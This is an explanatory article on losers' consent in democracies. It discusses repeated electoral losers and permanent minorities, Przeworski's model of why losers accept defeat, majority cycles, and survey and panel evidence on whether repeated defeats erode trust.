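# Repeated losers and permanent minorities: does consent to defeat depend on the prospect of winning later?

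## What are a repeated loser and a permanent minority?

In the study of elections, a repeated loser is a voter whose side has lost two or more consecutive votes. A permanent minority is a group that votes together, loses most of the votes that matter to it, and has no realistic prospect of joining a majority. Both terms are used in research on losers' consent, which means that the people who lost an election accept the result and the system that produced it. Democracies need this consent after every election and usually get it. Scholars dispute whether it weakens when the same people lose repeatedly, and how much it depends on their expecting to win a later vote.

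### Losers' consent

In *Losers' Consent* (first published in 2005), Anderson, Blais and colleagues (2007) argue that democratic procedures last only if those who lose an election accept the result. On the night of a defeat, the outgoing government still commands the police, the army and the civil service. Its leaders choose to hand them over, and refusing is much harder if their own voters accept that they lost.

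*Winners’ Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) draws on the book to divide consent into accepting the result, recognising the new government's right to carry out its policies, and obeying them. The crowds that stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 and the government buildings in Brasília in January 2023 rejected the result. A voter can also accept the result but refuse to obey the new government's policies. Consent rests on legitimacy, the belief that an institution or decision deserves acceptance even from those who dislike the outcome.

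Losing lowers people's opinion of the political system, and Martini and Quaranta (2019), in *Political support among winners and losers*, summarise the book's three explanations. Losers expect less from the coming years because the policies they prefer have become less likely. Defeat also feels bad, and that feeling spreads to politics in general. Finally, people like their opinions to be consistent, so voters whose choice has just lost find it easier to think badly of the process. Repeated defeat may not affect all three in the same way. Eight years without one's preferred policies are worse than four, but disappointment may fade in someone who has stopped hoping to win.

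The book's evidence included the European Values Study of 1999–2000. According to *Losers' Consent*, a project summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the team compared 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. Losers gave less support than winners on every dimension, including belief in the core principles of democracy. The team argue that defeat does more harm in new democracies because losers there have not yet learned to lose. Voters of the former ruling Communist parties, who had lost a system that guaranteed them victory, supported the democratic system less than other voters did. Yet they had at least as much confidence in parliament, possibly because their parties could keep fighting there.

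### Who counts as a loser

In a contest between two parties, the loser is usually obvious. When several parties share the seats and then bargain over a coalition, researchers need a rule, and most count a voter as a winner if the party they voted for entered government. Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, a working paper from the University of Gothenburg, applies this rule in the standard way, counting as winners those who voted for the president's party or coalition in a presidential system and those who voted for any governing party in a parliamentary system. The main alternative counts a voter as a winner if their party gained votes or seats since the previous election.

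The two rules can give opposite winners, as they did in Denmark in 2015. The Social Democrats gained three seats but lost the prime minister's office, while Venstre, the main centre-right party, lost 13 seats and formed the government. Venstre's voters won if winning is defined by office, but the Social Democrats' voters won if it is defined by votes or seats.

The choice matters more once a voter's history enters the picture. A pair of letters sums up the record over two elections, with the earlier result first. LL lost both, WL won and then lost, LW lost and then won, and WW won both. For people who voted for the same Danish party in 2011 and 2015, the records come out like this:

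| Party | Seats in 2007, 2011, 2015 | In government after 2011 / after 2015 | Record by office | Record by seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 45, 44, 47 | yes / no | WL | LW |
| Venstre | 46, 47, 34 | no / yes | LW | WL |
| Danish People's Party | 25, 22, 37 | no / no | LL | LW |

The letters describe voters, though, and voters can switch parties. A Dane who voted for the Social Democrats in 2011 and Venstre in 2015 has the record WW if a win means that the voter's party took office, although each party lost office in one of those elections.

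The most useful comparison for studying repeated losing is between LL voters, who lost both elections, and WL voters, who won the first and lost the second. The difference between the two groups estimates the effect of a second defeat in a row. The estimate is imperfect because LL voters often support smaller or more radical parties than WL voters do, and may have thought less of the political system before either election.

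There is decent evidence that voters themselves link winning to holding office. Dawson cites Stiers, Daoust and Blais (2018), who found that participation in government was the strongest influence on whether people believed their party had won. But Plescia, a political scientist in Vienna, suggests that some voters of governing parties may not feel like winners and some voters of opposition parties may not feel like losers. The timing of interviews can also make it hard to classify voters. Tomic and colleagues studied 35 elections, and in 15 of them interviewers questioned some or all voters before the parties had announced a government. The team classified those voters as winners if their party was in coalition talks on the day of the interview, even if the talks later failed. They dropped another 11 elections because the winner, or the likely government, was unclear.

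Party size complicates the rule further. In the same data, winners were 0.33 points more satisfied with democracy than losers on a five-point scale, but the difference shrank to 0.19 after controlling for the size of each voter's party. Part of the apparent effect of losing may therefore come from supporting a small party, as members of a permanent minority often do.

### A losing run, an excluded party, a fixed minority

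A losing run describes one voter's past and is a poor guide to the next election. It can end because the voter changes sides or because enough other people do. Supporters of a large opposition party that has lost twice are repeated losers, but they may be favourites to win the third time.

Some parties stay out of office for decades because the others will not govern with them. The Italian Communist Party held no cabinet post from 1947 until it dissolved itself in 1991, although for most of that time it was the country's second-largest party. Its voters could have left it, and the party could change; its main successor entered government later in the 1990s. A party outside the cabinet can also win on policy. Between 2001 and 2011 the Danish People's Party never joined the government, so by the office rule its voters lost every time. But its votes in parliament kept centre-right governments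 in power, and it obtained stricter immigration laws in return.

The position of a permanent minority is harder to leave, because language, religion, ethnicity or region fixes how its members vote. From 1921 to 1972 one unionist party governed Northern Ireland without a break, while most Catholics voted for nationalist parties that could never outnumber it. Changing her mind about taxes or housing did not bring a Catholic any closer to being in the majority. But a small group is not a permanent minority if larger parties court it or it regularly joins coalitions, even if it always votes along these lines.

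A single result cannot reveal a permanent minority, because the count can be the same whether or not the same people lose every time. Suppose 100 people vote on ten questions and each vote splits 60 to 40. If the 40 are drawn at random each time, each person loses four votes on average, and the chance that a given person loses all ten is roughly one in 10,000. If the 40 are the same people each time, they lose all ten.

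### What the surveys measure

Almost all the evidence on losers comes from surveys, and the answers measure different things. Researchers measure satisfaction with democracy by asking people how well democracy works in their own country. Many studies use this question because it appears in nearly the same words in surveys across the world. Most scholars read the answer as a judgement on how the regime is performing, but it also reflects opinions of the economy and the government of the day, and people may understand "democracy" differently from one language to another. A low score can mean that a loser rejects the system, but it can equally mean that she wants the present system to work better.

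An index of political trust measures trust in particular institutions, such as parliament, the government, parties and the courts, so it can show which of them voters are disappointed in. Trust need not move together with satisfaction with democracy. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Repeated electoral defeats have negative effects on political trust*, Dutch voters who lost two elections in a row trusted political actors less than those who lost once, but remained satisfied with democracy in general. Trust can also drop for reasons that have little to do with consent, since a voter may distrust a rival party's ministers and still obey every law they pass.

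Of the three, acceptance of a decision is the closest to consent itself, but researchers have measured it much less often. Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026), in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, asked 5,370 German adults to read five invented but plausible election results, each showing the division of seats, the coalition and the chancellor. The respondents rated how acceptable each result was from 0 to 10, and those who rated a result below 5 then said how likely they were to join a protest against it. They rated 55% of the results below 5 and leaned towards protesting against 23%. Acceptance fell by 2.2 points when a respondent's most disliked party went from no cabinet seats to half of them, but rose by only 0.7 when their favourite party made the same gain.

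These figures probably overstate the danger. "Not acceptable" may just be a strong way of saying "I would hate it", protest is lawful in a democracy, and respondents were reacting to hypothetical coalitions. Asking about a real vote avoids the last problem. Researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog asked British voters about the result of the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They found two distinct groups on the losing side, which an average for all losers would have hidden: "graceful" losers, who accepted that the vote had followed proper rules, and "sore" losers, who denied the outcome's legitimacy.

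In the elections that Tomic and colleagues studied, the size of the gap between winners and losers depended on the measure. Besides satisfaction, they asked whether the will of the majority should prevail even over the rights of minorities, and whether a strong leader who bends the rules is a good thing. Winners agreed more than losers did, but these differences were only about a third as large as the difference in satisfaction. The team therefore rightly object to the common habit of treating dissatisfied losers as losers who withhold consent. However, their own questions are about democratic norms, not whether a respondent accepts the result of a particular election. Elsewhere the gap extends beyond satisfaction. Moehler (2005), in *Free and fair or fraudulent and forged*, used interviews with more than 20,000 people in 12 African countries and found losers less inclined than winners to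 trust their institutions, to consent to the government's authority and to feel that voting matters.

### The size of the ordinary gap

The winner–loser gap is the difference in support for the political system between voters of the winning and losing sides. Dawson has assembled the largest collection of data on it so far, with over 1.2 million responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. He put every satisfaction answer on a scale from 0 to 1, estimated for each year how much more satisfied winners were than losers in the same country, allowing for age, gender and education, and fitted a trend through the yearly figures. The gap grew from 5.5 percentage points to 10.3. This is a real difference but far from a split into two hostile camps. On the four-answer scale that most of the surveys use, a gap of 10 points would appear if about three in ten losers answered one step below the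 winners and everyone else answered alike.

Winners' satisfaction barely changed over the three decades. Losers and nonvoters became less satisfied, until the two groups' levels of satisfaction were nearly the same. Weighting countries by population left the trend about as steep, so a handful of heavily surveyed countries does not seem to be producing it. Individual countries differ a great deal. The gap between winners and losers widened in Britain because losers became less satisfied, and in Poland because winners became more satisfied. In the United States it narrowed slightly while both groups became less satisfied.

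Dawson tested two explanations for why the gap widened. One is that when courts, civil liberties and fair electoral rules weaken, a government can do more to those who voted against it, so defeat has worse consequences. The other is that polarisation, meaning more intense dislike of the other parties, makes defeat hurt more. Using expert ratings from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on democracy, he attributes 27% of the widening to the decline of democratic institutions within countries, with an uncertainty range of 15% to 47%. Polarisation rose over the period, but its estimated share was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

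The second finding is not fully settled. Tomic and colleagues found the satisfaction gap widest among voters who felt most warmly towards their own party and most coldly towards the others. They interviewed voters soon after elections, whereas most of Dawson's interviews took place at various times between elections. Dawson suggests that feelings may be stronger in the first months after a vote.

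The institutional explanation also has a difficulty. Martini and Quaranta studied nearly 295,000 respondents in 30 European democracies between 2002 and 2015, and found that better government raised support among winners and losers alike but did not change the gap between them. Both their result and Dawson's may hold, because they studied the quality of the political process, including the rule of law and control of corruption, in stable democracies, while elections and freedoms deteriorated in many of Dawson's countries. Even by Dawson's own figures, nearly three-quarters of the growth in the gap is still unexplained, and his method would attribute to institutions the effects of anything else that worsened alongside them.

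He also cannot track individuals from one defeat to the next, because the surveys question new people each time. He notes that losers in Turkey, Hungary or South Africa are probably much the same people at every election, while in the United States the two sides have regularly changed places. The gap has grown most in countries with less alternation, meaning a change of the governing party or coalition through an election. Repeated defeat may be the cause, but long-serving governments may also weaken the institutions that protect everyone outside their camp. Distinguishing between these explanations requires surveys that question the same voters after each election.

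## Why might a losing side accept defeat because it could win later?

Most parties that lose an election obey the result rather than fight it, and the best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Adam Przeworski. In *Democracy*, the opening chapter of his book *Democracy and the Market* (1991), he calls democracy "a system in which parties lose elections" and stresses that nobody knows beforehand who will win. A party that loses under such rules has a reason to keep them, because the same rules may put it in power next time. Przeworski regards a democracy as secure once every serious loser sees things this way. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, an explainer by political scientists, quotes his test, which is that the losers want only "to try again within the same conditions under which they lost".

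Other theorists, including the economist James Buchanan, argue that the losers on one question may win on the next, because a different majority may form.

### Taking turns by coin toss

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), a later defence of the argument, Przeworski replaces the election with a coin toss that may be biased. The government stays on heads and leaves on tails. The winner takes more than half of what there is to share, up to a constitutional limit, and the loser gets the rest. At the end of the term, the winner decides whether to toss the coin again, and the loser decides whether to accept the toss or rebel.

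A losing side with a good enough chance of winning later elections does better by waiting than by rebelling, even though rebellion may well be better for it than a single term in opposition. The winner would gain in the short run by refusing to hold another election, but the refusal could provoke a rebellion that leaves it worse off than a term out of office would. Peace lasts as long as both sides expect more from continuing to hold elections than from fighting. Game theorists call such an arrangement self-enforcing, because no outside force has to hold the players to it.

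Choosing governments by coin toss also removes every other benefit of elections. A government that keeps or loses power by chance has no reason to please voters, so peace in this model comes entirely from both sides' expectation of taking turns in power.

### The loser's calculation in numbers

A simplified version, which is an illustration and not Przeworski's own model, shows how the parts fit together. Let w be the value to a party of a term in office, l the value of a term in opposition, and p the party's chance of winning each later election. R is the value of revolt, after allowing for the damage and the risk of failure. The discount factor δ measures how much the party cares about the future. If δ is 0.8, the next term counts for 80% as much as the present one, the term after that for 64%, and so on. The party accepts defeat if

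l + [δ/(1−δ)] · [pw + (1−p)l] ≥ R

The first l stands for the term in opposition that has just begun. The second bracket is what the party expects from any one later term, and δ/(1−δ) is the sum of the shrinking weights on all later terms. When δ is 0.8, this sum is 4, so all later terms together count four times as much as the present one.

Now set w at 1 and R at 2. Holding office for ever would be worth 5 on this scale, so a revolt worth 2 could be one with a 40% chance of permanent power and a 60% chance of nothing. If opposition is worth nothing at all, the party accepts defeat only if it has at least an even chance in later elections. The better its life in opposition, the smaller the chance it needs:

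| Value of a term in opposition (l) | Smallest chance of winning later (p) at which the party accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0 |

The prospect of winning and decent treatment in opposition can therefore substitute for each other. A party with no hope of winning still accepts defeat if l, the value of each term in opposition, is 0.4. The Danish People's Party had a high l because it won immigration laws from outside the cabinet.

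Patience matters just as much. If δ falls to 0.6 and opposition is worth nothing, the party revolts even if it is certain to win every later election, because the future is then worth only 1.5. A party rarely discounts the future so steeply, but its leader might, for instance if he is old or expects to go to prison after leaving office.

### What a second defeat changes

The inequality does not include past defeats. A party that has lost five times has the same reason to accept defeat as a party that has lost once, if both have the same chance of winning next time and would fare equally well in opposition. On this theory, repeated defeat weakens consent only by changing what the loser expects. The party may learn that its chances are worse than it had hoped, or the winners may have time to make those chances worse.

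To add learning to the example, suppose a new party knows nothing about its chances and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. By a standard result in probability, its estimate of p should be one in three after one defeat, one in four after two, one in five after three and one in six after four. If a term in opposition is worth 0.2, the party needs a chance of at least 0.31, so it accepts the first defeat and rejects the second. If a term in opposition is worth 0.3, it accepts three defeats and rejects the fourth. Real parties would probably last longer, since they can also wait another term and revolt later. The example still suggests that consent does not run out after a fixed number of defeats, and that parties give up sooner when they fare badly in opposition.

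A permanent minority can know its chances before it has lost any elections. Where a census predicts the vote, as it largely did in Northern Ireland between 1921 and 1972, the minority's chance of winning is close to zero at the first election and stays there. Such a group accepts defeat only if it is treated well enough or its prospects in a revolt are bad enough.

Przeworski's account of voting bears on the second of these. He argues that a vote, unlike a coin toss, shows each side roughly how many people would oppose it in a fight. He concedes that this forecast became less reliable once wars were fought by professionals with advanced weapons. Still, a group that wins a tenth of the vote learns that a revolt would probably fail. If its R is only 0.3, it will accept permanent defeat in return for as little as 0.06 a term.

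The inequality describes when a party obeys, which is different from losers' consent. A small group may obey because it is weak while thinking the system thoroughly illegitimate, so a minority's quiet is poor evidence that it is content.

### A chance of winning and a promise of good treatment

In the arithmetic, a share of 0.4 fully makes up for having no prospects, but Przeworski gives a reason to doubt that it would in practice. If decent shares were enough, rivals could agree to divide everything in proportion to their strength and would have no reason to alternate in office. He argues that no agreement can cover every situation in advance, and whoever decides the remaining cases can use that power to weaken the other side until the agreement is worthless. Taking turns in office deals with this problem because neither side keeps the power for good.

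A majority that expects to lose one day has a selfish reason to keep opposition bearable. A permanent minority lacks this protection and must rely on the majority's fear of unrest, the majority's goodwill, or an outside guarantor such as a court or a neighbouring state. As a minority's chances of winning fall, its treatment is therefore likely to get worse too.

The record of democracies offers some support for this explanation. Przeworski reports that democracies are more likely to fall when one party controls over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They are most stable when the head of government changes more often than once every five years but no more than once every two. This evidence cannot establish the direction of causation, however, since a party that wins two-thirds of the seats may already be bending the rules.

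Income matters far more than either. The average democracy with an income per head below $1,000, in 1985 prices, had an expected life of about eight years. No democracy had fallen at an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, explains the pattern with a model in which parties propose how to redistribute incomes, see the election result, and then either comply or fight to set up a dictatorship. In the model, parties in a rich country have too much to lose by fighting.

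Revolt in a rich country is worth so little compared with ordinary life under democracy that the loser accepts defeat at almost any p. If that is right, the prospect of winning later should matter least for obedience in the wealthy democracies that supply much of the survey evidence on losers. The income rule also holds less well than it once did. In 2020 the V-Dem project classed Hungary, which is well above the old Argentine income level, as an electoral autocracy. The governing party had changed the rules there while the losers kept contesting elections, so the problem was on the winner's side of Przeworski's bargain.

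### Majorities that shift

Around 1950 two economists working separately, Kenneth Arrow and Duncan Black, drew attention to majority cycles. In a cycle each option loses to some other option, so majority voting never settles on one. Suppose that three members of a village council must choose what to build:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | School | Road | Clinic |
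| Ben | Road | Clinic | School |
| Cara | Clinic | School | Road |

If the council chooses the school, Ben gets his worst outcome. He can propose the clinic, which Cara also prefers to the school, and they win by two votes to one. The clinic is Ann's worst outcome, so she can propose the road and win with Ben's support. The road is Cara's worst outcome, but she and Ann both prefer the school, so they can vote to bring it back. Whichever option the council chooses, the member who likes it least has an ally who will help overturn it.

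Arrow, Black and many of their readers saw voting cycles as bad news for majority rule. Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, was an early reply. Looking back on the argument in *Public Choice*, Buchanan (2003) recalls asking whether cycles might be the best thing that democracy could produce. He reasoned that if one option beat all the others and stayed in place, the majority would permanently impose its will on the minority. With a rotation, members of the minority could join the majority in a later round.

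Pluralists, who see politics as a competition among many overlapping groups, long held that democracy is stable when people who disagree on one question agree on another. In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), the political scientist Nicholas Miller noted that essentially the same patterns of opinion make majority decisions unstable. He argued that unstable decisions can keep the political system stable, because they give today's losers a reason to go on "playing the game".

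### One dominant division

The council's cycle disappears if Cara adopts Ann's ranking and Ben ranks everything in the opposite order. The school then beats the road, the road beats the clinic and the school beats the clinic, each time by two to one with Ben on the losing side. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, proves that a cycle never occurs when there is a permanent loser, meaning someone on the losing side of every possible pairing of options. The majority's ranking must then be the reverse of that person's, and because one person's ranking contains no cycle, the majority's can't either.

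But the absence of a cycle does not mean that anyone loses permanently. If a village hall is added to the original rankings and all three members rank it second, it beats every other option by two to one, so no majority wants to replace it. Every member gets their second choice and is on the winning side in two of the hall's three contests. Buchanan was therefore too quick to treat every stable outcome as a permanent imposition, since a compromise can protect a minority at least as well as rotation can.

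Ben's problem is that the same division decides every question. Miller observes in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that people often speak of "the majority" as if it were a single, identifiable group. That makes sense where religion, race or class defines the groups, and majority rule then seems to divide a country into permanent winners and losers. But when the majority is defined by opinions on particular questions, its members change from one question to the next.

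Miller's 1992 paper also provides a way to measure this difference. If two questions each split the public 60 to 40 and the same people are in the majority both times, 60% win on both questions and 40% lose on both. If opinions on the two questions are unrelated, 36% win both, 48% win one, and 16% lose both. The average person wins 60% of the time in either case, so unrelated opinions spread satisfaction more evenly without increasing it. In the paper, Miller qualifies his earlier argument by accepting that an even spread will not do much for stability if everybody is equally miserable.

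Mixed opinions also let minorities bargain. Someone who cares deeply about the question she is losing, and little about the one she is winning, can trade her support on the second for help with the first. Enough such people can form what the economist Anthony Downs called a coalition of minorities and defeat the majority position on both questions. In the example this would be hard, because the coalition would need about 71% of those who win one question and lose the other. If the same 60% are in the majority both times, no such coalition is possible, however strongly the 40% feel.

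### How often majorities really rotate

Grofman and Uhlaner note that researchers almost never observe literal cycles, although theory suggests that they should be common. Feld and Grofman agree that cycles are very rare in real decisions, but allow that some may go undetected. The usual explanation is that people arrange most political options along a scale, such as left to right, and like an option less the further it lies from their own position. Majority preferences then cannot cycle, and the favourite option of the voter in the middle beats all the others.

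This weakens Buchanan's case as a description of politics but does less damage to the broader idea. Miller shows that on such a scale there can be a permanent loser only if the middle voter stands at one end. In ordinary left–right politics the middle voter stands somewhere between the parties, so both sides compete for her and either can win. In Northern Ireland the main question was whether to stay in the United Kingdom, and a majority of voters stood at the same end. The middle voter therefore stood there too, which made a permanent majority possible.

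### Majority rule or a veto

Buchanan later put more trust in limits on the majority. He drew on the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who in 1896 had proposed requiring much larger majorities, such as five-sixths, for public decisions. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that simple majorities are safe for everyday legislation provided that nearly everyone agrees on the constitution that limits them. One reason was that when majorities rotate, people can take turns exploiting one another, which is fairer than always exploiting the same people but still wasteful. Tullock had imagined farmers who each want the community to pay for repairing their own local road. Changing coalitions of farmers can vote the repairs through, so the community spends far too much on roads, and those outside the winning coalition help to pay.

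McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues instead that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because it makes a bad decision easiest to overturn. Suppose eight voters are split into groups of three, three and two that all want different things. If a decision needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the group of two is as useful a partner as the others. If it needs six, only the two larger groups can pass it together, and neither needs the smallest. A higher threshold protects people who like the current arrangement by making it harder for those who dislike it to change it.

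McGann's proof applies to someone who does not know in advance which minority she will belong to, and who can find partners once she learns this. It offers little to a group that already knows it is in the minority. If 60 people in every 100 always vote together, the other 40 cannot overturn anything under majority rule, but a two-thirds threshold would at least let them block new harm. McGann's argument is persuasive for countries with several parties that all need partners, but the case for a veto is much stronger in a country divided into two fixed blocs.

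### Parties, beliefs and principle

Both theories fit parties better than they fit voters. A party can organise a revolt or join a new coalition. A single voter can do neither, but unlike a party, she can switch sides, stay at home or lose faith in the institutions. Her party's leaders have their own careers to think of, so they may accept a result that she finds intolerable. Evidence that parties comply is therefore weak evidence about their voters' attitudes.

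Nobody can observe p, the loser's chance of winning later, so the loser acts on its own estimate, which can be badly wrong. The side that lost the 2020 American presidential election had good prospects by ordinary standards, and it won the next one. Yet in January 2021 a crowd of its supporters stormed the Capitol. Many of them believed that the other side had stolen the election, and people who believe this have little reason to expect a fair chance in the next one. Surveys and experiments can test whether losers who do expect to win again give the system more support.

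The largest omission from this explanation is that a voter may accept defeat on principle, because she thinks the vote was fair and other people's opinions count as much as her own. Przeworski rejects this idea, saying he knows of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people comply with the result. In *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?*, he adds that self-interest is enough to explain why parties obey and that cultural explanations are highly unlikely.

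He may be right about parties, but losers can have more than one reason to accept defeat, even if one would be enough. If revolt in a rich country is so unattractive that self-interest would keep almost any loser obedient, we cannot infer from losers' obedience there whether they also have principles. The "graceful" losers of Britain's 2016 referendum accepted the result although they had no second vote to expect, but they may have described their own attitudes too kindly. A permanent minority is a harder test because its members cannot be accepting defeat in the hope of winning later.

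## Do repeated defeats reduce support for democracy more than a single defeat?

In Przeworski's theory, a second defeat matters only if it changes what the losers expect. Most survey researchers start instead from how losing feels. They argue that voters can put one defeat down to bad luck, but that a run of defeats starts to look like exclusion, and voters then blame the system. Surveys that question each person once seemed to support this argument, but the results are more mixed in studies that follow the same people through several elections or assign defeats at random.

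### Surveys that question people once

The claim that repeated defeats reduce support for democracy more than a single defeat goes back to *Losers' Consent*, which traced how satisfied the supporters of particular parties were with democracy over several decades. It found that satisfaction fell further after a second consecutive defeat, when a party had missed its first chance to return to power, and that trust fell only after the second defeat.

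These surveys interviewed different people each time. Kern and Kölln (2017) point out in *The Consequences of Repeatedly Losing on Legitimacy Beliefs* that this method works only if parties keep the same voters. Suppose a party has 100 supporters, of whom 60 rate democracy at 6 out of 10 and 40 rate it at 4. The average is 5.2. If half of the 60 move to another party after a second defeat, the average among the remaining 70 is 4.9, although nobody has changed their mind about democracy.

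Later studies asked respondents how they had voted in the last two elections. Curini, Jou and Memoli (2011), in *Satisfaction with Democracy and the Winner/Loser Debate*, did this for 31 countries, using the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which asks voters in many countries the same questions. They also measured each voter's distance from the government on a left–right scale. People who had just lost were less dissatisfied if they had won the election before. Among people who had won both times, only those with views very close to the government's were more satisfied.

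Chu, Chang and Wu (2014), in *Consenting to Lose or Expecting to Win*, also used recalled votes from this project. Both teams found that voters who had lost both elections (LL) were the least satisfied with democracy, but they disagreed about voters with one win and one defeat. Curini and colleagues found that the latest election counted most, so voters who lost and then won (LW) were more satisfied than those who won and then lost (WL). On this view, a loser's discontent mostly lifts with the next victory. Chu and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart, which suggests that having won at all matters more than when it happened, and that one victory goes on reassuring voters after their party has lost office.

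Both studies relied on people remembering votes from up to six years earlier. Curini and colleagues checked the totals against the real results. In the latest election, 49% of respondents said they had voted for the governing parties, compared with 45.9% of actual voters. For the previous election, the figures were 50.4% and 49%. The differences are small, but totals can match even when many individuals are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The mistakes may also not be random. If losers who are fairly happy with the new government are the most likely to misremember voting for it, the LL group loses its most contented members, and repeated losers look unhappier than they are.

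### The test for extra harm

A low score for LL voters does not show that a second defeat does more damage than the first. Take four groups who rate their trust in politics from 0 to 10:

| | WW | WL | LW | LL | Cost of a defeat after a win (WW − WL) | Cost of a defeat after a defeat (LW − LL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra harm | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra harm | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

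In the upper row, losing the latest election lowers trust by 0.8, and having lost the one before lowers it by another 0.4. LL voters have the lowest trust because these two effects add up, but neither defeat makes the other worse. In the lower row, the latest defeat lowers trust by 0.8 after a win and by 1.3 after a defeat, so a defeat does 0.5 more harm when it follows another. People who say that defeats accumulate usually mean a pattern like the one in the lower row.

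The test needs all four groups. Comparing LL with WL shows only whether an earlier defeat still matters to people who have just lost. Comparing LL with LW shows the ordinary gap between current losers and winners among people who lost last time.

Read this way, the one-off surveys hint at extra harm from repeated defeats. Curini and colleagues found that an earlier win raises satisfaction among current losers but has little effect on current winners, unless they are close to the government. In the table, WW would drop to 5.6, the level of LW, while WL stayed at 5.2 and LL at 4.8. A defeat would then lower satisfaction by 0.4 after a win and by 0.8 after a defeat. The finding by Chu and colleagues is compatible with either answer. If WL and LW voters are equally satisfied, the second defeat lowers satisfaction more than the first only when their shared score is closer to WW's than to LL's.

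The test can also miss extra harm among the people who have lost most often, because someone who already rates their trust at 1 out of 10 cannot rate it much lower.

### Six years with the same Dutch voters

Kern and Kölln used the LISS panel so that nobody had to remember a distant election. The panel is an online survey of Dutch households drawn at random from the population register. Between 5,394 and 6,811 people answered the same political questions each year from 2007 to 2012. The Netherlands held elections in November 2006, June 2010 and September 2012, and panel members reported their vote about a year after the first and three to six months after the other two. The reported votes differed from the official results by an average of less than one percentage point per party.

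Their 2017 conference paper became a journal article in 2022, with the number of tests increased to 16. The tests cover every combination of two periods (2006–2010 and 2010–2012), two definitions of winning (entering government or gaining vote share), two outcomes (satisfaction with democracy and an index of trust in the government, parliament, politicians, parties, the legal system and the police) and two comparisons (LL with WL and LL with LW).

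A voter who chose the Socialist Party in both 2006 and 2010 would be LL (lost both times), because the party stayed in opposition. A voter who chose the liberal VVD in both elections would be LW (lost, then won), because the party moved from opposition to leading the government.

The main method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose trust rises from 4.8 to 5.0 among voters who lose again, and from 4.8 to 5.3 among voters who lose and then win. The estimated effect of losing again, rather than winning, is −0.3, although trust rose in both groups. Comparing changes removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as a lifelong suspicion of politicians. This works only if trust would have changed by the same amount in both groups had both lost, or both won, the second election.

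None of the eight tests showed a statistically reliable fall in satisfaction. The estimates in the 2017 paper were all negative but too small to distinguish from zero, so a slight effect remains possible.

Trust differed between LL and LW voters in both periods and under both definitions. The estimated effect was 2.1% to 7.1% of the full range of changes that respondents reported, from the steepest fall to the steepest rise, which does not mean that trust was 7.1% lower. The largest estimate is a bit over two-fifths of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. Distrust grew towards the government, parliament, politicians and parties, so voters were not just reacting to a cabinet they disliked.

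The authors checked the assumption of parallel movement by running the same calculation on the year before each second election, when the two groups should have moved together. The groups did so in seven of eight checks. The exception was trust in 2006–2010 with winning defined by office, which produced the 7.1% estimate, so the authors withdrew their causal claim for it. The largest estimate that passed is 4.5%.

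The smallest estimate, from 2010–2012 with winning defined by vote share, is also fragile. The 2017 paper had found no reliable fall in trust for the same elections and definition. It used different control variables and a broader index that included trust in the European Parliament and the United Nations.

LL and WL voters had all just lost, and comparing them gives no consistent evidence that a second defeat did harm. Trust did not differ reliably between the two groups in 2006–2010. In 2010–2012, it changed more favourably among people who had lost twice than among those who had lost once, under both definitions of winning. The difference was 0.17 of a standard deviation when winning meant having one's party in office.

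The surprising result depended on one party's voters. In 2010 the radical-right PVV of Geert Wilders won 24 of the 150 seats and agreed to support a minority government from outside the cabinet. It withdrew that support in 2012 in a dispute over spending cuts, which brought on an early election in which the party lost ground. Its voters were therefore in the WL group under both definitions, and they distrusted politics far more than other voters did even before the election. With PVV voters excluded, LL and WL voters no longer differed when winning was defined by office, and LL voters had lower trust than WL voters when it was defined by vote share. The paper attributes the original result to PVV voters' low initial trust, although comparing changes in trust removes most such differences. The collapse of their party's deal may also have lowered their trust during those months.

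Earlier defeats thus made little difference, while the latest result had a consistent effect. The authors see a recency effect, in which people discount older defeats and a win can restore their trust. That interpretation is reasonable, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effects of defeats accumulate. The claim in the paper's title comes from comparing LL with LW voters, but the LL voters had just lost and the LW voters had just won, so a single defeat would also produce a gap between them. To show that repeated defeat does extra harm, this gap would have to be larger than the one between WL and WW voters, and the 16 tests do not include WW voters.

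The gap between winners and losers may come mainly from winners' gains rather than losers' declines. Kern and Kölln cite Esaiasson (2011), who studied 38 national elections and found that the gap often arose because winners became more satisfied while losers' satisfaction held steady. In Kern and Kölln's own data, trust rose generally after the 2012 election, so repeated losers may have missed a gain that new winners made, rather than lost trust.

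The 2017 paper also tested the effect of a third defeat. Of its 1,877 voters, 221 had lost all three elections by vote share. Their trust after 2012 was about 5% lower, on the same scale, than that of people who had lost twice and then won. The difference was no longer reliable when winning was defined as holding office. This comparison is also between current losers and current winners.

The design may understate the harm for two reasons. The analysis excludes nonvoters, so it misses anyone who stopped voting after a defeat. The 2022 article also controls for each voter's view of the economy. Losers often grow more pessimistic about the economy once the other side takes over, so this control may remove part of the effect of losing.

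Another worry is that people may have voted for whoever looked likely to win, in which case winners and losers would have differed from the start. The authors answer that the 2010 result was hard to predict. Respondents in a separate election survey expected the Christian Democrats, the VVD and Labour to win 26 or 27 seats each, but they won 21, 31 and 30 respectively.

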